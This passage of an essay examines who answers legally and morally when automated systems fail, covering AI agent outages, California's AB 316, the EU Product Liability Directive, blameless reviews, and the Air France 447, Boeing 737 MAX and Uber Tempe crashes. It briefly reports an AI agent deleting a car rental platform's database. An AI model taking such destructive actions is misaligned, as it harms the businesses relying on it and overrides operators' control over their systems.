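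Orosz also concedes that companies like Amazon give engineers strong incentives to use agents for as much work as possible, which "naturally leads to overuse". A manager at Meta told him that performance reviews there now consider each engineer's token usage, which here means roughly the amount of text their AI tools process. Low usage alone does not count against an engineer, but managers see someone with both low usage and low impact as a "blatant low performer".

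An engineer whose company pressures her to use an agent can still be careless if she lends it administrator credentials, since the company didn't pressure her to do that. But spending half an hour on permissions doesn't improve the numbers in her performance review. And if a foreseeable risk is enough for fault, then managers who reward heavy use and leave no time for precautions are at fault too.

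## The case that companies, not individual operators, should answer

If an engineer, her manager and the team that set her permissions all contributed to an outage, a customer harmed by it will struggle to find out who did what. The customer could instead claim compensation from the company, which can then work out who was responsible among its own staff. The company chose the tools and the deadlines, it keeps the profits, and it can insure itself. Some people care less about who pays than about what the company learns, and argue that an inquiry should find out what failed and punish nobody. The same people often support both ideas, but the first doesn't guarantee the second, since a company could easily compensate its customers in full and then fire the engineer.

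### Two ways to make a company pay

Suppose Marta works for a firm that sells app-controlled thermostats. One January, she asks an AI agent to tidy up some old code, glances at the result and releases it as an update. The update switches the heating off overnight, and pipes freeze and burst in 300 homes. Repairs cost €10,000 a home, or €3 million in all. On a salary of €70,000 a year, Marta would need more than forty years to earn that much.

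Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. The homeowners would have to show that Marta was careless, perhaps because any competent engineer would have tried the update on one boiler first. If they succeed, the firm owes them €3 million even if its managers did nothing wrong. But if Marta tested the update properly and no reasonable test would have found the fault, she was not negligent and the firm is not vicariously liable. The homeowners would then need another ground for their claim, such as a contract or a mistake by the managers.

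This is a problem for AI agents, which can do harm without any human having been careless. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) argues that the law can deal with many mistakes by agents, but that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. The legal scholar Anat Lior has proposed extending the employment rule to cover such cases, so that whoever deploys an AI answers for it much as an employer does for staff.

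Under strict product liability, the homeowners have to show that the update was defective and that it burst their pipes, but not that anyone was careless. One argument for this rule is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 proposal that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The thermostat firm could send every update to ten homes one day before the rest, which Marta may have no power to arrange. It can also spread the cost of the accidents that still happen across its 200,000 customers, so that €3 million comes to €15 each.

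One worry about holding companies liable is that a firm may treat damages as an ordinary expense and skip testing if insurance is cheaper. That may be tolerable when a failure bursts pipes, since damages pay for new ones, but not when it kills people. Another worry is that the company may be one person. A freelance developer who sells an app is both the operator and the company, so moving liability from one to the other doesn't help her.

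### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, is narrower than either rule. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law creates no new right to compensation, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability.

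The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for California's senators, notes that there were no examples of a defendant using the excuse successfully. Its one example of an attempt is a Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

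The bill's author wanted to make companies that benefit from AI responsible for the harm it causes, but the rule applies to "a person or company", according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025). So if the homeowners sued Marta personally in California, she could not blame the agent either.

AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI, but a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of "any other person or entity". TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier wording might exclude such evidence, and senators clarified the point in September 2025. The exception is reasonable, since the developer of a sound agent shouldn't have to pay for a customer's misuse. But it also lets the developer argue that the engineer misconfigured the agent, and a jury could then divide the fault between them, as one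 in Florida did between Tesla and a driver.

### What the EU's Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union has gone much further with its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law and treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. Its preamble calls liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technology. A manufacturer must pay if its product was defective and caused certain kinds of damage. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires.

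Several of the rules fit Marta's case well. The thermostat firm cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arrived in an update after the sale, because it controlled the updates. It also cannot exclude its liability in the small print. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for homeowners to prove, they need only show that one is likely. The court must then presume the defect exists unless the firm proves otherwise.

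The preamble also states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is hard to reconcile with a defence elsewhere in the directive, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts will have to decide whether an agent's unexpected behaviour is a defect nobody could have discovered or a known risk of selling agents.

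The most important provision for moral crumple zones prevents the manufacturer of a defective product from reducing what it owes an injured person by showing that someone else's mistake contributed. The thermostat firm could not pay a homeowner less by blaming a careless installer, though it might later recover some of the money from the installer. But a court may reduce the payment if the injured person was at fault, so an operator hurt by her own machine could still lose compensation because of her mistake.

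The directive also leaves many losses uncovered. It compensates only individuals, not companies, and it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It excludes property used only for work, so a dentist could not claim for her flooded surgery, though a family could claim for a ruined kitchen. Nor does it cover pure economic loss on its own, such as a week's hotel bill for a customer whose house was freezing but whose pipes survived.

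Most cloud outages fall outside these limits. PocketOS, the car rental platform whose database an agent deleted, is a company, and it used its data for professional purposes. Even if PocketOS were in Europe and could prove the agent defective, it would get nothing under the directive and would have to rely on its contracts or on national law. Clients of a bank's AI agent may be no better off. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its agent causes, and the directive would make a firm that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

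Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and injured people generally cannot rely on it against a private company until they do. By June, about a third of member states had draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), but Austria's government had still not introduced a bill in parliament five days before the deadline. Products already on the market before 9 December stay under the old law unless someone later modifies them substantially.

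The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new rules. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI, and such rules do not by themselves entitle people harmed by a product to compensation.

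### Asking what failed instead of who

On 28 February 2017, Amazon staff were trying to find out why the billing system for S3, AWS's storage service, was running slowly. One of them typed a command to take a few servers out of service, but got part of it wrong and removed far more. Two other parts of S3 depended on those servers, including the index that records where every stored file is. Both needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 in northern Virginia took more than four hours to recover, and many websites and apps failed with it. For the first two hours, Amazon could not update its status page properly because the page relied on S3.

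In its public account, Amazon describes the person who mistyped the command only as "an authorized S3 team member using an established playbook". It mentions the error in one sentence and then discusses the tool, which had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and refuse any command that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also began checking its other tools for similar weaknesses.

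The typing mistake caused the outage, but people will always mistype, so a tool that refuses dangerous commands gives better protection than telling everybody to type more carefully would have. When Amazon explained the Kiro outage eight years later, it put "user error" first.

Software companies call this kind of inquiry a blameless review. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the idea in a 2012 article. Engineers involved in an outage describe what they did, what they saw, and what they expected to happen, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argues on practical grounds that an engineer who expects to lose her job will leave out the embarrassing parts, which are usually what the company needs to know. In Marta's case, a good reviewer would spend little time on why she skipped the test and much more on why the firm's software let one person update every customer's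 heating without a test.

Under the approach in Google's 2016 book on running large computer systems, reviewers assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, so they cannot conclude that somebody was reckless. If Marta had switched off a safeguard to win a bet, her managers would have to deal with it separately, as a disciplinary matter. A "blameless" review therefore doesn't guarantee that nobody will be punished.

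Aviation has a similar idea, called just culture, but its rules limit the protection. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects staff whose actions were in keeping with their experience and training, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". It also does not protect anyone who seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional duty. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, though the regulator may still record it.

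The safety specialist David Marx divides behaviour into three kinds, which would apply to Marta roughly as follows:

- She mistypes a number in the update. This is human error, and her manager should console her and fix the process.
- She skips the test because everyone on the team does, and nothing has ever gone wrong. This is at-risk behaviour, and her manager should coach her and find out why the shortcut became normal.
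- She knows that the last two untested updates cut off people's heating, and releases this one anyway so that she can leave early. This is recklessness, and it may deserve punishment.

Many mistakes with AI agents probably belong in the middle group. An engineer who has approved two hundred harmless commands may approve the next without reading it, and so may most of her colleagues. The psychologist James Reason, whose work did much to spread the idea of just culture, recommended asking whether a comparable person would have done the same. This is the rough test suggested earlier for the operators at Three Mile Island. If a whole team has picked up a bad habit, passing the test suggests that punishing one member is the wrong remedy, even though the habit is still unsafe.

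Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, thinks who draws the line for recklessness matters more than where it is. If Marta's firm decides whether she was reckless, the people judging her may include the manager who set the deadline.

### The problem of many hands

If everyone contributed to a harm, there is a danger that nobody will have to answer for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made this objection in a 1996 article, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. We normally blame people who both caused a harm and were at fault for it. In an organisation, the person whose action caused the harm may have been following instructions, while the person who made the bad decision may never have touched the software. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson had earlier used about government officials. This is one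 way a responsibility gap can appear, even though several people did something slightly wrong.

AI agents may spread responsibility across more people. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that an agent's actions emerge from its training data, design and inputs in ways that no individual fully controls, so the failure becomes "everyone's and no one's". They do not think this excuses the humans who set the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. But these could be three people at three companies, each of whom could truthfully say that the other two share responsibility.

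The law handles compensation fairly well. Under the EU directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies can settle their shares afterwards. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software. She also complained that software companies claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming responsibility for them. The directive forbids such disclaimers for the damage it covers.

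Paying for harm does not settle who deserves the blame, and Nissenbaum wanted to keep liability separate from blame. If Marta's manager had refused her request for a test boiler, the firm or its insurer would pay the €3 million, and the manager might well be promoted. A court can sometimes convict the company itself, as a French court convicted Air France and Airbus over Flight 447, but the people who made the decisions may still go unnamed.

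Thompson's later answer was to make people responsible for the design of the organisation and not only for its failures. The thermostat firm could make one manager responsible for the safety of its release process, with the power to stop a release. After an accident, that manager would have to explain why one engineer could update every home at once, so nobody would need to trace each person's part in it. Blameless reviews often do something similar on a smaller scale by giving each repair an owner and a deadline. This works only if somebody checks that the repairs are made. If the same outage happens a year later because nobody made the repair, it is much harder to assume that everyone did the right thing with the information they had.

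Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make a related proposal for government offices. They use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost when an organisation adopts an AI system, and argue that these result from design decisions and are not inevitable. They call for clear and just lines of human accountability, and for the people who work with an AI to be able to verify that it is working correctly. The second condition is essential because an organisation that met only the first could name an engineer as accountable for each agent without giving her any way to check it, deliberately creating a moral crumple zone.

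Schmitz and Bryson also describe a bargain in which civil servants give up much of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. An engineer whose employer urges her to use agents but has not yet written rules for them has no such protection.

### Whether the individual escapes

Vicarious liability does not release the employee. The homeowners could sue Marta as well as the firm, though they would have little reason to, since the firm has the money. But even if they sued only the firm, they would have to prove that she was careless, so their lawyers would go through her evening's work in open court. Strict liability would expose her to less of this scrutiny, because the case would depend on the update.

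The employer may also try to recover the money from the worker. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked with him. The father won compensation from their employer, whose insurer paid and then sued the son in the employer's name. Britain's highest court ruled against the son by three votes to two. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the worker had colluded or acted wilfully. German labour courts hold employees liable for none of the loss if their negligence was slight, part of it if ordinary, and usually all of it if gross.

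None of this protects Marta's job. A firm that has just paid €3 million may want to show its insurer that it has acted, and dismissing her is quicker than rebuilding the release process. European aviation law limits employers' power to punish staff over what they report, but a blameless review at a software company is usually only company policy, which managers can abandon under pressure.

Lawsuits also discourage the honesty that such reviews depend on, because the other side's lawyers can use a frank account of what went wrong. The EU directive lets courts order companies to hand over relevant evidence. Aviation partly avoids this problem by keeping its accident investigations separate from lawsuits. International rules make prevention the only purpose of an investigation, and American law bars the use of the official accident board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Strict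 liability also helps a little. The claim does not depend on Marta's carelessness, so admitting that she skipped a test adds less to it.

A company can control who pays for a failure more easily than who is disgraced by it. Amazon never named the person who mistyped the S3 command, or said in its public account whether that person was disciplined. It could keep the name private because thousands of people worked at AWS. At a firm with three engineers, every customer with a flooded kitchen could probably work out who Marta was.

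## Whether pilots could have prevented the accidents they were blamed for

Elish's argument depends on how much control the operator had, because an operator who could easily have prevented an accident is not a moral crumple zone, however harshly newspapers treat her. Aviation is a good place to check, because flight recorders preserve what pilots did and said. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346. In all three crashes, people blamed the pilots for failing to deal with a problem that began with a faulty sensor reading.

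### Why it is hard to take over from a machine

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate, which are often the hardest. Operators of an automated plant have to watch a machine that almost never fails. When it does fail, they have to control a process they may not have touched for months, in conditions the machine could not handle. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a pilot whose autopilot switches off has no time to do this.

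Experiments by Wickens and Kessel in 1979 showed part of the difficulty of monitoring automation. Volunteers either steered a marker on a screen with a joystick or watched an autopilot steer it, and had to signal when the marker suddenly began responding differently. Those steering noticed sooner, apparently because they could feel the change through the stick.

Attention also drifts. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simple simulator by hand while an automatic system checked the engine gauges for faults, and they had to step in if it missed one. They caught about a third of its misses when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when watching the gauges was their only job, but pilots usually have other tasks at the same time.

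Elish writes that pilots' awareness generally decreases as automation increases, and cites a 2014 study by Casner and Schooler whose results were more mixed. They interrupted 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, the pilots spent less of their thinking on the task at hand and more on planning the flight ahead (56%, against 29% with less automation). But when everything was going to plan, about a fifth of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight.

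Some piloting skills also fade. In another 2014 study, Casner and other colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

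This research suggests that the crew of Flight 447 faced the kind of problem that automation makes people worse at, because they first had to recognise an instrument failure. It cannot establish that any particular crew was helpless.

### The last minutes of Flight 447

The plane, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened from flight recorders that lay on the seabed for 23 months.

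Soon after 2 a.m. GMT, the captain left the cockpit for a scheduled rest without formally saying which of the two copilots was in charge. The one flying was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of plane and its sister model. His colleague was 37 and had 4,479. The plane was on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in cloud, crossing a belt of storms near the equator.

At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which an Airbus's computers override any input that would make the plane stall, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection.

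A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots learn in their first few hours of training to recover by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle and lets the plane pick up speed.

The younger copilot said "I have the controls". The plane was rolling right, and he corrected it with movements far too large for that altitude while pulling the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly. At 2:10:16, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and began reading out the messages on the cockpit's central screen, none of which mentioned unreliable speed readings. He then noticed that they were climbing and told the younger man several times to descend. The younger man lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, and the plane kept losing speed.

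At 2:10:51, the stall warning started again and this time did not stop. The copilot applied full power and kept pulling the nose up. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain came back at about 2:11:42. The plane was passing 35,000 feet and falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still pointing up and its wings meeting the air at more than 40 degrees. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, having sounded for 54 seconds, although the plane was as deeply stalled as it would ever be. It stopped because the measured speed had fallen below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treat readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid, and the warning can't sound without a valid reading.

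About half a minute later, the copilot pushed the nose down. This was the right way to correct the stall, but it made the readings valid again, so the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which stopped the warning but made the stall worse. The alarm continued to work this way for the rest of the flight.

The recordings end at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Nobody had sent a distress message.

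### Whether another crew would have crashed

At first, the pilots needed to do very little. Even in alternate law, the plane would have stayed roughly level without any nose-up or nose-down input, and small corrections would have controlled the roll. The airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to ignore the speed display and set the nose angle and engine thrust to values from a table. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 at most. If the crew had held the plane steady for about a minute, they would probably have flown on to Paris.

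Recovery became much harder once the plane had stalled. By about 2:12, according to the BEA, only an "extremely purposeful crew" that understood the situation well could perhaps have regained control.

The investigators then asked whether another crew in the same position would have done the same. Their answer depends on which mistake one considers.

- Surprise in the first few seconds would have affected any pilot.
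- Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. But in the earlier cases of lost speed readings at cruising altitude that investigators studied, no crew had carried out its emergency manoeuvre.
- Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. Almost every other crew that heard one in such circumstances had found it surprising and irrelevant.
- The copilot kept the nose up. The BEA found his first sharp pull fairly easy to understand, since he was startled and his display may have shown that the plane had dropped about 300 feet. It found his persistence much harder to explain.

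The last point counts most heavily against the pilots. Other crews had lost their speed readings while cruising, and none had strayed far from their flight path. A comparable pilot might well have forgotten the procedure and doubted the warning, but probably wouldn't have climbed 3,000 feet.

The investigators offered several reasons why this pilot did. Green bars on his display, which show a pilot where to point the nose, had vanished and then reappeared, and when the stall warning began they were indicating a climb. He had been trained that a shaking plane could be flying too fast as well as too slowly, and he later said, "I have the impression we have speed". He may have shared a common belief that an Airbus cannot stall, which is true only in normal law. He also may not have taken in the word "stall", because another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning.

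Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller.

The pilots of Flight 447 could have saved the plane with the controls they had, but they did not understand what it was doing. The operators at Three Mile Island were in the same position, except that they had no gauge that showed what was wrong, while the pilots heard a synthetic voice repeat "stall" for almost a minute. The pilots seem to have made a grave and unusual mistake in a situation for which hardly any crew had been properly prepared.

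### How the blame moved from the pilots to the companies

American coverage of the final report on Air France Flight 447 concentrated on the pilots' grave mistake. Elish quotes a typical CNN story from 2012, which said the pilots "did not know how to react". Readers learned only in the second half of the story that Airbus had already recognised a problem with the probes. The trade site AVweb wrote in *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* that the investigation "faults the pilots' actions" while finding that their training met regulatory standards.

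Nobody could have known about the copilot's inputs until searchers recovered the flight recorders in 2011, and the story Elish quotes appeared three years after the crash. The technical inquiry supplied the evidence against the pilots. This timing fits poorly with Elish's view that blame settles on operators soon after an accident.

The BEA's conclusions do not apportion blame and have two parts. The first lists six events in sequence: the faulty speed readings and five things the crew did or failed to do. The second explains those events and is mostly about things other people controlled: weak reporting of earlier incidents, missing training, the lack of a clear message about the speeds, and a stall warning that pilots had reason to distrust. A reporter who read only the first part would sincerely believe that the pilots were to blame.

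The companies had known about the icing for years. An Associated Press investigation, recalled in Newsday (2026), found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. Air France had begun replacing the probes and finished the first plane two days before the crash. The European regulator had considered the problem and decided not to require the change.

French courts took a long time to agree on what followed from this. According to the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, and appeal judges sent it to trial in May 2021. Even the prosecutors argued at that trial that a conviction was "impossible", according to the magazine Airways. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" between them and the crash, according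 to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecutors then appealed, although they had asked for an acquittal.

On 21 May 2026, the court of appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash (Daily Sabah, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026).

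In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris lists six faults and says that each contributed to the deaths in an "indirect, but certain" way. Four are Airbus's. It did not provide a simple message explaining the failure when it occurred, did not introduce a new stall-recovery procedure before the crash, and was slow to warn airlines. It also rated the loss of speed readings "major", when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to ground the plane. The other two faults are Air France's. It did not train its crews for this situation, and it made poor use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The airline's representative had told the court that it could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary".

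The companies had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash. The court found that the case file did not support this. Experts thought the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, and the court reasoned that a crew with the right procedure could have saved it, so the failure to provide one mattered.

In France, a negligent company can be convicted of manslaughter even if it contributed only indirectly to a death, but an individual who contributed indirectly must have committed a more serious fault. This helps to explain how two companies could be found guilty without any manager being on trial. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son and leads a Brazilian victims' association, told the Associated Press that he wanted the executives of the time to go to prison.

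The court fined Air France and Airbus €225,000 each, the maximum. Each fine comes to less than €1,000 per person killed. The court also found the companies liable for damages, according to Newswav's *Air France, Airbus found guilty over 2009 Rio-Paris flight crash*. For companies of this size, the fine matters mainly because of its effect on their reputations.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, so the conviction is not final. Airbus (2026) pointed out that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. The Court of Cassation will review whether the judges applied the law correctly, not the facts of the crash. It can uphold the conviction, annul it, or send the case back for another trial.

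### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Flight 447 the automation withdrew and left the pilots to cope. On the 737 MAX it worked against them.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS read the wings' angle from only one of the plane's two sensors. If that sensor was wrong, the software would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

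A few minutes after Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the automated system MCAS began pushing the plane's nose down because a badly calibrated angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

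Neither pilot had been told that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual and their training for the MAX. Boeing reasoned that an MCAS misfire would resemble a "runaway stabiliser", an older kind of failure. 737 pilots were supposed to know the checklist for that failure from memory, and it ends with switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. A different crew had switched off the motor on the same plane the night before and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit.

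Boeing cited that earlier flight when Indonesian investigators published their first findings in November 2018. In its statement, the company drew attention to the airline's maintenance and to the checklist, and noted that the previous crew had used the checklist, implying that the crew who died had not.

By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had reminded pilots of the checklist, and airlines had learned about MCAS. The plane crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the stabiliser motor. But they had left the engines at take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

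Some people still blamed the pilots for a time. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the procedures. A month later, US congressman Sam Graves told a hearing that pilots trained in the United States could have handled the situation.

Official inquiries then moved most of the blame to Boeing. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser's movement alone, without the shaking control column and other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The Indonesian investigators' final report, a month later, listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, its use of a single sensor and its failure to tell pilots about MCAS. It also listed faults in the repair of the sensor and in the crew's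 handling of the emergency. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had made faulty technical assumptions and concealed information, and that the FAA had supervised it badly.

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. About $1.77 billion of this was for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request. Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. He had dealt with the FAA over the manual but had not designed MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

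The investigators never fully agreed on the pilots' role. When Ethiopia's final report in December 2022 attributed the second crash to MCAS, the NTSB objected that the crew could still have recovered the plane using existing procedures. The BEA also thought the report had neglected the crew's performance, which included leaving the engines at take-off power throughout.

### What the manufacturers assumed about pilots

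Airbus and Boeing made a similar mistake before any of these pilots took off. Engineers grade each possible failure by how bad its consequences would be, and the grade determines how much protection the plane needs against it. The consequences often depend on what the crew does, so the engineers have to assume how the crew will respond. Airbus rated the loss of speed readings "major" on the assumption that pilots would control the plane, diagnose the problem quickly and apply the procedure. The BEA concluded that these assumptions did not hold in the accident. Boeing gave the same rating to an unwanted push from MCAS in normal flight, assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

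This weakens the case against the pilots considerably. The manufacturer had in effect used them as a safety device without properly testing whether they could do the job. If ordinary pilots cannot do what the calculation requires, the calculation is wrong no matter who is flying. The people who made it had years to check it, while the copilot on Flight 447 had less than a minute before the plane stalled.

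It is reasonable to expect airline pilots to know how to recover from a stall. Those who still blame the pilots can argue that no aircraft could be certified without assuming some competence, and that airlines pay pilots partly to handle such rare emergencies. But the BEA found no convincing sign that airlines' training built or maintained this skill, and pilots cannot easily practise it on their own at 35,000 feet in an airliner.

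### How far the 2026 judgment helps the pilots

The judgment strongly supports those who think pilots are singled out for blame. The French airline pilots' union SNPL, a civil party to the case, welcomed it in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) as recognition that the crash was not "an isolated human error". After an eight-week hearing, the court rejected the companies' defence that the crew was to blame, based on evidence about training and design that the 2012 headlines had mostly left out.

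The pilots may still have been at fault. They were not on trial, so the court did not need to decide how much they were to blame. Calling the companies "solely" responsible also goes further than the BEA's evidence, which includes inputs that no earlier crew had made in the same circumstances. The six faults the court found fit a more modest conclusion, that the copilot's handling directly caused the stall and the companies were to blame for leaving him so badly prepared for it. His share of the blame is smaller than the early coverage suggested, but probably not zero.

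The judgment can also be read as an answer to Elish, since it shows that a court can trace the causes of a crash to a design office or a training department and convict the companies responsible, instead of leaving the blame with the operator. But these convictions took 17 years and came after a dismissal and an acquittal, and the relatives had to keep the case going against companies with far more money. The trial court had also found negligence in 2023, and it differed from the court of appeal mainly over whether that negligence had certainly contributed to the crash. The pilots' reputations therefore depended on a fine point about causation, which the Court of Cassation may yet reopen. All three pilots died in the crash, but a surviving pilot could have been blamed for the stall for the rest of his career.

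Blame shifted from the pilots to the plane much faster with the 737 MAX, largely because there was a second crash. When a different crew from a different airline lost the same model in a similar way less than five months later, it became very hard to believe that the first crew had just been unlucky or incompetent, and regulators around the world grounded the plane within days. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on pilots to remember the checklist.

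## Who was held responsible after crashes of partly automated cars

After a fatal car crash, police choose whom to investigate, prosecutors choose whom to charge, and a jury may decide who pays. Three crashes from 2018 and 2019 have each led to a court outcome for at least one driver or company. In Tempe, Arizona, Uber was testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, an employee whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake. The cars in Gardena, California, and Key Largo, Florida, were Teslas with driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching and stay ready to act.

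### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was unhurt. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data, counting back from the impact:

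- **5.6 seconds:** The radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds:** Using a laser scanner, the software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". At each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.
- **2.6 seconds:** The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she too would travel along the next lane.
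- **1.5 seconds:** It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her.
- **1.2 seconds:** It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. There was no longer room to steer around her. The software registered an emergency, and then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to.
- **0.2 seconds:** The pause ended. The software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.
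- **0.02 seconds:** Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber expected its safety drivers to watch for such people, and their training course included jaywalkers. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

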